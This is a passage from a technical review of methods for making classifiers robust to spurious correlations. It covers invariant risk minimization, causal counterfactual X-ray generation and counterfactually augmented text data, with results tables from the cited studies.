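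Invariant risk minimization doesn't need altered copies of images, unlike penalties that require the same output for an image and its altered version. Consistency training applies that kind of penalty to language models, using prompts with and without a misleading cue. Invariant risk minimization does require knowing which environment each example came from, and the misleading correlation has to vary between environments while the relationship to be learned stays fixed. Two random halves of one dataset have the same correlations, so comparing them wouldn't show which ones are misleading. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable may create new misleading correlations or disturb the relationship to be learned. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, agreement across the training environments extends to all others if there are enough training environments and they differ enough.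 The number needed generally grows with the number of input features, though two were often enough in their experiments.

### Digits shifted to the other side

Zhang and colleagues, who built deep CAMA, object that invariance between known environments doesn't protect against new manipulations. Suppose one environment contains centred digits and the other contains digits shifted left by half the image. They argue that a model trained with the penalty would very likely fail on digits shifted right.

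The objection is sound for this case. A flexible network could learn one set of patterns for centred digits and another for left-shifted ones. If it classified both confidently and correctly, no rescaling would help in either environment, so the penalty would be close to zero. Training would not have determined its answers for strokes on the far right. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a more general version of this problem. It constructs a nonlinear model that behaves like the ideal invariant one on nearly all of the training data, with a very small penalty. On a test environment far enough from the training ones, this model gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on almost all inputs.

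The best reply is that the method addresses a different kind of change. In coloured MNIST, the test images contain the same shapes and colours as the training images, and only the relationship between colour and label changes. The method can extrapolate from training environments in which colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time to a test environment in which it does so 10% of the time. Arjovsky and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an outcome has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂. The best weights for X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in one environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other. If the model uses X₁ alone, the best weight for X₁ is 1 in both environments, and the model remains correct however much someone later changes X₂.

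The objection also applies to the alternatives, such as label-only training on rotated images, and to deep CAMA before fine-tuning. If someone can identify right shifts as a concern, adding randomly shifted digits to the training set is the more direct solution.

### How well the penalty works

When the misleading feature is known and easy to edit, the available comparisons favour editing it. In Ilse and colleagues' experiments on coloured MNIST, invariant risk minimization reached 70.8% accuracy on the training domains and 66.9% on the test domain, even though its settings were tuned on the test domain. Training with random changes of hue and position did better on both. On PACS, invariant risk minimization averaged 70.7%, about midway between ordinary training and training with the selected colour changes.

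Results on other data are mixed. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) points out that different methods often define invariance in contradictory ways, and that none consistently performs best on benchmarks of real-world changes. For language, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises a 2021 case study in which invariant risk minimization performed little better than ordinary training on natural data. Its success depended on the sample size and on how common and strong the misleading correlation was.

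The penalty encourages a stable relationship between features and label, which need not run from cause to effect. This matters when the label causes the input, as a digit causes the strokes on the page. The label then has no causes among the input's features, so, as Jiang and Veitch observe, a rule that uses only the label's causes is useless. The strokes can still have a stable relationship to the digit.

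The most favourable recent evidence includes a case of this kind. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared the penalty with ordinary training on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created misleading cues by inserting a word that tended to match the label, by having a hidden cause influence both the label and the cue, and by selecting examples so that the label and cue appeared together more often than usual. Each cue was stronger in one training environment than in the other, and its relationship to the label was reversed in the test.

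In all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, the penalty improved accuracy under the reversed cue, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and lowered in-distribution accuracy, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. It also worked on the film descriptions, where Grunenwald and colleagues treat genre as a cause of the text, though they had kept the proportion of each genre the same across environments.

The conditions suited the method unusually well. Grunenwald and colleagues designed the environments so that the strength of the cue varied between them, which may not happen in natural groupings of data. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, so the experiment does not test the flexible networks for which *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* predicts failure. In the earlier work they review, the method had limited benefits when the environments were natural genres of text, and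 worked better when researchers had built environments that differed in a known bias.

In later tests with less artificial cues, the penalty reduced reliance on the association between gender and profession in short biographies, and on actors' names that correlated with the label. The names were harder to handle because they also carry meaning that can be useful for the task, and the result depended on choosing λ carefully.

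## Chest X-rays generated with one patient variable changed

The variables that describe a patient can affect one another. In pleural effusion, fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall and compresses the lung. An X-ray edited to show an effusion should therefore show a smaller lung, but not an older patient, even though effusions are more common in old age. A causal graph shows which variables affect others and which are only associated. However, someone has to draw the graph, and the generator has to learn an equation for each arrow. Ibrahim and colleagues examined whether this extra work produces better training data than simpler ways of generating scans.

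### Three ways to change a variable

Suppose someone adds an effusion to the scan of a healthy 50-year-old. The fixed method, like most ordinary image generators, keeps every other variable at its old value, so the patient remains 50 and the lung stays the same size. The associational method redraws the related variables from the values that usually accompany an effusion. This shrinks the lung but also tends to make the patient older. The causal method follows the abduction, action and prediction steps that define a counterfactual. It changes only the variables downstream of the effusion in the causal graph, so the lung shrinks and the patient remains 50.

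Each method can produce images in two ways. Editing regenerates a real scan with new values, which preserves much of the patient's anatomy. Sampling creates a scan of a fictional patient from random numbers and a chosen set of values. Because sampling has no original to copy, the fixed method draws each variable independently, the associational method draws each one given those already chosen, and the causal method draws effects given their causes.

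### Coloured digits with a known graph

Real scans have no true counterfactuals to compare generated images with, so Ibrahim and colleagues began with coloured digits generated from their own equations. They made four datasets, each with a different causal graph, and trained one generator per method on each dataset. In one dataset, the digit influenced the background colour, which in turn influenced the colour of the strokes. The table shows how well the generated images agreed with the true equations after the researchers set one variable. The scores are log-likelihoods, so higher is better, and a gap of 2 means one result is about seven times as likely as the other.

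| Variable set | What should happen | Fixed | Associational | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | Background colour follows | −2.65 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Background colour | Stroke colour follows | −2.61 | −0.65 | −0.66 |
| Stroke colour | Background colour stays | −0.84 | −2.63 | −0.83 |

The fixed method failed when changing a variable should also have changed its effects, and the associational method failed when the change should have left the variable's causes alone. The causal method was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in every test on all four datasets.

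This advantage depends on having the right causal graph. In another of the datasets, thickness influenced brightness and brightness influenced colour. The researchers kept the data but reversed the arrows in the graph. Setting the brightness then wrongly changed the thickness and failed to change the colour. In each test, the causal method did no better than the worse of the simpler methods. Each simpler method makes only one of these two errors, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that someone unsure of the graph may do better with a simpler method.

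*Causal-Adapter* (2025), which adds a causal graph to a ready-made text-to-image generator, tests the effect of a single wrong arrow, a less extreme mistake than reversing the arrows. The pictures showed a pendulum, a lamp and the pendulum's shadow. When the lamp moved, the error in the shadow's length was 0.235 without a graph, 0.104 with the wrong graph and 0.051 with the correct one. A partly wrong graph was therefore still useful, as with deep CAMA. It did not help on brain scans, where the error in the requested brain volume was 0.142 without a graph, 0.145 with a wrong arrow and 0.090 with the correct graph.

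### A false link between sex and effusion

For the main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues used about 187,000 scans from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. In their graph, age influences effusion, and both influence lung volume. Sex affects the image but has no arrows to or from the other three variables. Patients with an effusion were 63.1 years old on average, compared with 58.7 for those without one. The researchers acknowledge that this difference doesn't prove that age causes effusions, but assume it does for the experiment.

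The edits also changed attributes that should have stayed the same according to the graph. Changing the effusion status shifted the patient's apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with the associational method, compared with 3.8 for the causal method and 3.5 for the fixed one. But when the researchers changed lung size, which should not affect the diagnosis, even the causal method flipped the apparent effusion status in 31% of scans.

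They then created a misleading link between sex and diagnosis by selecting which scans to train on. With a 90% link, 900 of every 1,000 men are healthy and 100 have an effusion, and the proportions are reversed for women. The generators learned from these biased scans. For every real scan, the researchers added a synthetic one, with the proportions reversed. The 1,000 synthetic men include 100 healthy ones and 900 with an effusion, so in the combined data half the men are healthy and sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. The researchers trained a classifier on the combined data and tested it on unbiased real scans. They repeated this for several strengths of the link, and with some labels hidden, for 21 settings in all.

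Each score is an AUC, the percent chance that the classifier ranks a random scan with an effusion above a random scan without one, so guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The last column averages the scores across the four link strengths that the researchers tested with 1% of the labels.

| Synthetic scans added | All 21 settings | No link, all labels | 95% link, all labels | 1% of labels |
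|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 91.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| New samples, fixed | 80.7 | 92.0 | 82.2 | 79.1 |
| New samples, associational | 82.2 | 91.0 | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| New samples, causal | 82.3 | 91.8 | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| Edited scans, fixed | 79.8 | 91.2 | 82.6 | 76.7 |
| Edited scans, associational | 81.5 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 78.8 |
| Edited scans, causal | 81.7 | 91.6 | 84.3 | 79.1 |

When the data had no link to correct and no missing labels, training on synthetic scans changed the AUC by less than a point in either direction, so it did little or no harm to ordinary accuracy.

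On average, the associational method beat the fixed one by 1.5 points with new samples and by 1.8 with edited scans. The causal method added another 0.2 and 0.1 points, respectively. Nearly all of the graph's benefit for accuracy thus came from knowing which variables are related, rather than from knowing the direction of the arrows between them.

When all labels were available, even this benefit was small and the three methods gave similar results. The benefit grew as labels became scarce, probably because a generator that relates age, effusion and lung volume can use the known values to fill in the missing ones. New samples also worked better than edited scans when labels were scarce. The edited scans looked more realistic but were less varied, because there were few labelled originals to edit.

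A 95% link lowered the AUC by 9.6 points, but the best of the six treatments recovered only 2.5 of them. In a few settings, the synthetic scans made the AUC worse. With a 90% link and all labels, for instance, new samples from the causal method lowered it from 85.1 to 83.5.

In the most extreme case, every man in the training data was healthy and every woman had an effusion. The classifier then scored 50.3 on unbiased scans, no better than guessing, and synthetic scans raised this only to about 52. The generators had learned from the same data, which contained no sick men or healthy women, so they couldn't separate the appearance of an effusion from that of a woman's chest. A random hue shift avoids this problem because it isn't learned from the biased images.

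### The side effect on age, and a second hospital

Ibrahim and colleagues also split the patients into five age groups and measured the gap in AUC between the best and worst groups, though they had not tried to correct for age. The associational method did the least to narrow this gap. When it changed a scan to show a healthy patient, it also tended to make the patient look younger, and when it added an effusion, it tended to make the patient look older. Its synthetic scans therefore weakened the link between sex and effusion but strengthened the link between age and effusion.

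The same side effect appeared on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a different hospital. For this test, the generators and classifiers were trained on biased CheXpert scans with 10% of the labels.

| Synthetic scans added | AUC on MIMIC-CXR | Gap between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 8.7 |
| New samples, fixed | 89.2 | 5.5 |
| New samples, associational | 89.0 | 7.0 |
| New samples, causal | 89.2 | 5.2 |
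| Edited scans, fixed | 89.1 | 6.2 |
| Edited scans, associational | 89.4 | 7.7 |
| Edited scans, causal | 89.7 | 6.7 |

All six treatments transferred, with gains of about two points. The rebalancing was meant to close the gap between men and women, which started at only 2.1 points and fell to between 1.9 and 2.0. The direction of the arrows in the assumed graph affects the age gap more than the AUC, but the fixed method avoids the side effect without any graph. The causal method matched the associational method's accuracy without widening another gap, which counts in its favor if the assumed graph is right.

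The experiment also depended on knowing which link was misleading. Ibrahim and colleagues had made the link themselves, so they knew that sex was the variable to correct and which proportions would cancel the bias, but a hospital would first have to discover the problem.

In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used generated scans to test classifiers instead of training them. They generated 16 versions of each test scan, covering two sexes and eight ages, and averaged the classifier's loss over the versions. They then deliberately biased a classifier by raising its scores for women in three steps. The ordinary loss barely changed over the first two steps, from 0.444 to 0.445 and then 0.443, before rising to 0.502 at the third. The averaged loss rose at every step, from 0.594 to 0.724, 0.771 and 0.919. The test still requires a list of suspect variables and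 a generator that can change them without changing anything unrelated.

### Specialised generators

Few hospitals have enough annotated scans to train such a generator from scratch. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) start from a generator already trained on one large collection. They add a small set of new weights that let the patient variables control the image, and adapt the part that encodes and decodes images to the new hospital's scanners. With 5% of the new hospital's data, their model, RadCF, successfully changed the view of a scan in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the same model trained from scratch on the same data.

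The view is the direction from which the machine takes the picture. Very ill patients often lie down for an X-ray while others stand, so a classifier may learn to predict the diagnosis from the view. Xing and colleagues built training sets in which view and effusion were increasingly correlated, then changed only the view of each test scan. The share of scans for which the predicted diagnosis changed rose from 11% with no correlation to 47% with the strongest. The AUC on real scans stayed between 72 and 84 throughout, so it was a poor indicator of how much the classifier relied on the view.

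They also expanded the training data with scans in which the view had been changed. Unlike Ibrahim and colleagues, they compared this with repeating real scans that had rare combinations of view and diagnosis. The table shows their results for the strongest link between the two.

| Training data | AUC, real scans | AUC, view changed | Diagnoses that change with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased scans only | 70.3 | 53.1 | 59.3% |
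| Rare combinations repeated | 73.4 | 58.1 | 46.8% |
| Crops, rotations and colour changes | 71.4 | 52.8 | 65.5% |
| Scans with the view changed by RadCF | 71.2 | 68.3 | 11.5% |

Only training on the generated scans made the classifier largely independent of the view, but repeating the rare scans during training worked slightly better on real test scans. Those test scans had the same link between view and effusion as the training scans, so the first column doesn't show how well the classifiers would do on unbiased data. When the training data had no such link, the classifier trained with generated scans had an AUC of 85.2, compared with 84.1 for the untreated classifier.

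The other two columns rely on generated test scans. Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF for training and a separately trained one for testing, so that the classifier could not succeed by learning patterns specific to one generator. The two versions may still share faults. In a separate check of RadCF's edits, an independent classifier's prediction matched the original effusion status in only 73% of the scans whose view had been changed, though some of the mismatches may be the classifier's own errors.

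RadCF kept the other variables fixed, so none of these results required passing a change along a causal graph. Using a graph would not change how the view is edited, because in the one that Xing and colleagues consider plausible, the view affects only the image. The two methods differ only for a variable that affects other variables, such as effusion. Xing and colleagues also tested this case, letting an added or removed effusion change the view as it might in a hospital. In the cases where the view changed, the effusion edit succeeded 82.7% of the time both with and without the graph, but the images made with the graph were less faithful. Xing and colleagues did not test whether those images make better training data.

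### Pairing a scan with its altered version

The classifiers described so far were trained on generated scans as extra labelled examples. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, used generated scans for invariance-based training instead. Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to represent two versions of one image similarly and different images differently. The versions usually come from crops and colour changes, which do not reproduce the difference between two X-ray machines. Roschewitz and colleagues paired each real scan with a generated version showing how it would look if another scanner had taken it. For mammograms, their causal graph had a single arrow, from scanner to image.

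They also trained a comparison network on the same real and generated scans, without indicating which scans belonged together. A simple classifier then predicted the scanner from each network's representation of a mammogram. It was right 85% of the time after ordinary contrastive learning, 87% after training with unpaired generated scans and 68% after training with pairs. Pairing the scans made the network's representation depend less on the scanner, but adding the generated scans alone did not.

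Pairing also helped in diagnosis, mostly where labels were scarce or a scanner was rare. The researchers froze each network and trained a small classifier on top of it to estimate breast density. On a Vietnamese dataset not used in the earlier training, pairing raised the AUC by 4 to 6 points with roughly 560 to 1,120 labelled scans. The differences faded with more labels. In nearly every comparison, pairing did at least as well as adding the scans unpaired, and its gains were more consistent.

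The generator did not have to be very good. One that fooled a scanner classifier only 49% of the time still produced pairs that did no harm, and better generators helped mainly on the rarest scanners. Preserving the patient's anatomy matters more, because the network learns to ignore any difference within a pair, including an accidental change to a tumour. In another experiment, Roschewitz and colleagues changed the patient's sex instead of the scanner. This narrowed the gap between men and women in pneumonia detection on all three datasets, but slightly worsened the results for men on one of them.

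Which variable a network should ignore depends on the task. In *Pixel-Level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline the lungs. An effusion hides part of a lung, and networks then tend to draw the outline too small. The effusion is therefore the manipulation to ignore in this task, so the researchers paired scans with and without one, as well as scans from different scanners. They measured the overlap with outlines drawn by hand, where 100 is a perfect match. For patients with an effusion, the score was 84.8 without pretraining, 90.3 after pixel-level contrastive learning with ordinary edits and 91.1 with generated pairs. The last gain, 0.8 points, is small given that the test used 70 annotated images and scores varied by more than three points between repetitions. The researchers also caution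 that their causal graph is an assumption and may not hold in practice.

A generator can also change the diagnosis itself. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes a method that turns mammograms into healthy versions and adds these to the training set. Recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds, rose for all four classifiers, by up to 4.6%, but some also raised slightly more false alarms. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 20%, the gains were 0.6% to 1.3%. Much of the 4.6% gain may therefore come from the classifier calling scans positive more readily.

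## Sentences edited to change their label

Turning a diseased mammogram into a healthy one intervenes on the label itself, and people can make this kind of change to text by hand. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One reviewer had described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and given 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, which made the review positive.

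Both versions mention a sports movie, but one is positive and the other negative, so those words don't help predict the label in this pair. Suppose 70% of reviews containing "horror" are negative. If workers reverse every verdict and leave the word in place, 70% of the edited versions are positive, so "horror" appears equally often with each label in the combined data. This breaks the misleading link by changing the label and keeping the cue, whereas replacing a cow's background changes the cue. Nobody therefore has to know beforehand which words are misleading.

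Training on the edited reviews alone doesn't make a classifier robust, because the edits reverse the misleading links between words and verdicts. A linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 80.0% of original test reviews correctly but only 51.0% of edited ones. Trained on the edited versions instead, it scored 91.2% on edited reviews and 58.3% on originals. Trained on both, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews, and words such as "horror" and "romantic" no longer predicted the verdict.

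The table compares this mixture with an equal number of original reviews, about 3,400 in each case. BERT is a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, while the recurrent network was trained from scratch. The last three columns show the classifiers' results on other kinds of writing.

| Classifier and training reviews | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
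| Linear, originals only | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Linear, originals and edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
| Recurrent network, originals only | 80.4% | 59.6% | 65.9% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Recurrent network, originals and edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 82.7% | 68.7% | 86.2% |
| BERT, originals only | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, originals and edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

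Kaushik and colleagues tested five classifiers on the three outside sources, and training on the edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In-distribution accuracy fell by at most two points for the classifiers in the table. For BERT, this drop disappeared when the edits were added to 19,000 original reviews. Its accuracy on original reviews stayed at 93.2%, and its accuracy on edited reviews rose from 88.3% to 93.9%.

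### Sentence pairs and equal amounts of ordinary data

The results were less favourable for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Kaushik and colleagues found that a network given only the hypothesis could correctly label 69% of the pairs in SNLI, a large collection based on image captions, because the people who wrote contradictions tended to use words such as "nobody".

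Workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of about 1,700 pairs to produce each of the two other labels, which gave 8,300 training pairs. BERT trained on these pairs scored 64.6% on test pairs with edited premises and 73.5% on ordinary test pairs. After training on 8,300 ordinary pairs instead, it scored 44.6% and 77.8%. But the edited test pairs came from the same editing process as the training edits, so the model had already seen this kind of manipulation in training.

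*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the same 8,300 pairs but tested it instead on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from ten other sources. The model did better when trained on the edited data than on the 1,700 original pairs alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 unedited pairs.

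Training on the edited data also lowered accuracy on a set of challenge examples in which every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true". These words do not change the right answer, but they contain a negation, which models tend to associate with contradiction. Accuracy on these examples was lower than after training on either the equal-sized ordinary set or the 1,700 original pairs alone, so adding data to the original pairs had made the model less robust here.

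Huang and colleagues suggest that minimal edits add too little variety, since edited pairs mostly reuse the people, places and actions of their originals. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. They also cite evidence that crowd workers take about as long to edit an old example as to write a new one, which removes the economic case for editing. Khashabi and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for question answering, where edited data helped only if each edit cost much less than a new question.

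### What happens to the words nobody edits

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced the problem to relevant words that editors leave unchanged. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady beside her two children, who are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children near her are eating something. An editor can make the hypothesis contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, number words appear unchanged under both labels, as "horror" did in the reviews, and the model learns to ignore them too.

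They show this with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature equals y times a fixed mean, plus random noise with variance 1. For example, the verb could have mean 0.6, the number word 0.8 and a misleading feature 1. These values meet their condition that the squared means of the relevant features add up to 1. The model predicts y from a weighted sum of the features, fitted by least squares to unlimited data.

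1. Without edits, each weight is the feature's mean divided by 1 plus the sum of all the squared means, here 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 + 1 = 3. The misleading feature gets the largest weight.
2. A perfect edit reverses the label and moves both relevant features by twice their means, to where the other label would have put them. The misleading feature keeps its value under the opposite label, so over the combined data it is unrelated to y and gets no weight. The other two weights are then the means divided by 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 2.
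3. An incomplete edit moves only the verb. The number word now keeps its value under the opposite label as well, so it also gets no weight. The verb's weight is 0.6 / 1.36 = 0.44.

The last column of the table gives the average squared difference from the ideal model's output on test data where the misleading feature is pure noise. The ideal model uses only the relevant features.

| Training data | Verb weight | Number weight | Misleading weight | Error |
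|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| Both relevant features edited | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the verb edited | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |

Incomplete editing can do more harm than good even though it removes the misleading feature. The classifier stops using a useful feature that was left unedited, whereas in the three-cue example it relied on a misleading cue that was left untreated. If q is the sum of the squared means of the edited features, the error after incomplete editing is 1/2 − q/(1 + q). This exceeds 1/6, the error without edits, whenever q is below 1/2. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.767, which these formulas don't reproduce. By either threshold, editing only the verb, with q = 0.36, gives a higher error than not editing at all.

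### Transfer between kinds of edit

To measure the effect on real sentences, Joshi and He sorted the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit. The types include word swaps, which replace a few words with others of the same grammatical class, and phrase swaps, which replace a short phrase. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and their 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on edits of every type. They compared it with a baseline trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

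| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Number word | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on word swaps or insertions raised accuracy by about four points on the same type of edit but lowered it on nearly every other type. The largest drop was 14 points, on negation edits after training on insertions. Training on phrase swaps transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others.

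On BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on one type of edit mostly raised accuracy on the others. Training on word swaps raised accuracy on all four other types tested, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on number words. Training on negation, however, lowered accuracy on word swaps and phrase swaps by two to three points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits. The rest were ordinary questions, which may have kept the model from underusing features that the edits left unchanged.

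The same explanation accounts for the effect of dataset size. On MNLI, training on edited data worked better than training on ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. As a dataset grows, ordinary examples keep adding new relevant features, while editors keep making the same few kinds of change. Pretraining matters for a similar reason. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edited data and 59.7% after training on ordinary data, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%. If a model has already learned to use many relevant features, training that leads it to neglect some of them does more harm.

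Editing can also strengthen a misleading link, because it balances labels only for the words that editors leave in place. Editors often insert "not" to turn an entailment into a contradiction, which adds another contradiction containing a negation. Joshi and He found that contradictions made up an even larger share of the hypotheses with negations in the edited data than in the original data. Accuracy on the "and false is not true" examples fell from 57.5% with ordinary data to 49.6% with edited data. On naturally written MNLI pairs with a negation but no contradiction, it fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

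Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the neglect of unedited features "myopia". They argue that it does less harm in film reviews because a review has few relevant features and a worker who reverses the verdict has to change most of them, whereas changing one detail is enough to create a contradiction. They compare the direction of a model's weights with that of the ideal weights, which also gives a break-even point of q = 1/2 in the example with three features.

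Fan and colleagues' remedy adds two invariance-based terms to the training loss. The first is the invariant risk minimization penalty, with the original and edited data as the two environments. They use it to find relevant features shared by both sets, though on its own it might seem likely to discard a relevant feature that was not edited, because such a feature predicts the label in only one environment. The second term penalizes differences in the misleading features within each pair. Together, the two terms improved accuracy on new kinds of text by 1.0% to 5.9%.

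### Editing the writer instead of the verdict

The alternative is to leave the label alone and edit a nuisance attribute, as with the cow's background. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to clinical notes. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can learn to predict the diagnosis from a caregiver's writing style. That link no longer holds at another hospital. The ideal training set would include the notes that every caregiver would have written about each patient.

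In their causal graph, the patient's condition Y influences the medical content X\*, and the content and the caregiver C together produce the note X. Only the link between Y and C can change from one hospital to another. They also assume that the content can be recovered exactly from the note. Under these assumptions, they prove in three steps that one classifier has the best worst-case performance across all possible links between Y and C.

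1. Take any classifier that uses only the content. Its error depends only on how content and condition go together, and the caregiver influences neither, so the error is the same under every intervention on C.
2. Now assign caregivers at random. Once the content is known, the rest of the note gives no further information about the condition, so the best classifier for this population uses only the content.
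3. Any other classifier does at least as badly in this population, which is one of the possible cases. Its worst-case error therefore can't be lower.

The classifier that is best when caregivers are assigned at random therefore has the same error under every intervention. A classifier that also uses style could still be more accurate at the original hospital, where style helps predict the condition, so the guarantee does not rule out a loss of in-distribution accuracy.

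Feder and colleagues then bound the error when the edited notes are only approximations. With N original notes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a classifier h chosen before seeing the data:

error(h) ≤ error on edited notes(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / N) + D + λ.

The error on the left is for randomly assigned caregivers. With 10,000 notes and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. N counts only the original notes, however many versions of each the researchers generate, because an edited note does not add a new patient.

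If the edits are perfect, the bound needs only the first two terms on the right. D measures how much the distribution of edited notes differs from that of the notes each caregiver would really have written, averaged over caregivers. In the proof, λ is the ideal classifier's error on the edited notes plus its error on perfect ones. Neither term shrinks as N grows, so more data cannot make up for systematically bad edits. A stock phrase that appeared in every generated note and no real one would raise D to its maximum of 1 and make the bound useless, even if the classifier ignored the phrase.

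The obvious alternative to editing is to give extra weight to notes with rare combinations of caregiver and condition. Suppose two conditions and two caregivers are equally common and 95% of patients see the usual caregiver for their condition. In 1,000 notes, the 50 unusual ones then get a weight of 10 each and the other 950 a weight of 0.53, so half of the total weight rests on 50 notes. Reweighting finds the right classifier with unlimited data, but its error bound widens as the link between caregiver and condition gets stronger, while the bound for perfect edits does not widen.

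### Clinical notes and restaurant reviews

An editor needs to know about the patient to estimate what another caregiver would have written. If a doctor treats many patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings, naively imitating that doctor's style would add invented readings to other patients' notes. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients by medication and laboratory results. They assume that among matched patients, the choice of caregiver is unrelated to the notes each caregiver would write.

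Their main clinical method produces vectors rather than readable text. A language model turns each note into a vector. The researchers then take a matched patient whose discharge summary was written by the other caregiver, subtract the vector of that patient's earlier note from the vector of the summary, and add the difference to the vector of the first patient's earlier note. Economists use the same reasoning, called difference-in-differences, to estimate a policy's effect by comparing regions that previously followed similar trends.

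The classifiers were trained on notes from a Boston hospital and tested on notes from other sources. For identifying medical conditions, the edits raised precision (the share of detections that are correct) by more than seven points and recall by more than eight compared with ordinary training. They also did better than reweighting, invariant risk minimization and another invariance penalty. The gain was smaller on a third task, finding personal details left in anonymised notes. On a score that combines precision and recall, ordinary training reached 66.9 on the outside notes, reweighting 70.0 and the edits 71.9. Examples that a language model generated without matching patients reached 66.5, slightly below ordinary training, though they gave the best score on notes from the original hospital, 80.4 against 79.3.

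An experiment on restaurant reviews gave a similar ranking. Feder and colleagues selected training reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the overall rating. GPT-4 then rewrote reviews to mention the food or leave it out, guided by reviews with matching ratings.

| Training data | Accuracy, no added link | Accuracy, misleading link added |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 85% | 64% |
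| Original reviews, reweighted | 84% | 68% |
| With rewrites in the style of a random review | 80% | 62% |
| With rewrites in the style of a matched review | 84% | 70% |
| With food mentions changed, using matched reviews | 84% | 75% |

The same language model wrote all three sets of rewrites, so differences of up to 13 points between them came from the choice of what to change. Like the selected transformations for images, this method works only if someone has already identified the misleading attribute.

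Feder and colleagues also deliberately degraded the edits in simulated data, where they could calculate the perfect ones. With 600 examples and a strong misleading link, training on the edits usually beat reweighting, even when the edits moved the nuisance attribute only about a fifth of the way to its new value. With more data, accuracy after training on imperfect edits levelled off, while reweighting kept improving and overtook training on the worst edits. The bound predicts this pattern.

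An edit can also be fluent and plausible but rest on a wrong guess about the writer. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) describes a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and the rest are sarcastic. A positive review could come from a straightforward reviewer who liked the product and would have written a negative review if they had disliked it. It could also come from a sarcastic reviewer who disliked the product and would have written a neutral review if they had liked it. An editor who assumes the more likely case, that the reviewer is straightforward, writes only the negative version, so the classifier is never trained to treat the neutral version the same way as the original. The mistake is in the abduction step,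 which should keep every plausible set of circumstances. Mouli and colleagues suggest giving editors several possible contexts to write for.

### Edits written by language models

If crowd workers repeat the same few changes, a language model might supply the missing variety at little cost. Some evidence supports this. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples while adding one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. For sentiment, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, generated edits that could change more of the text. In some settings these worked better than minimal edits by people, both in and out of distribution.

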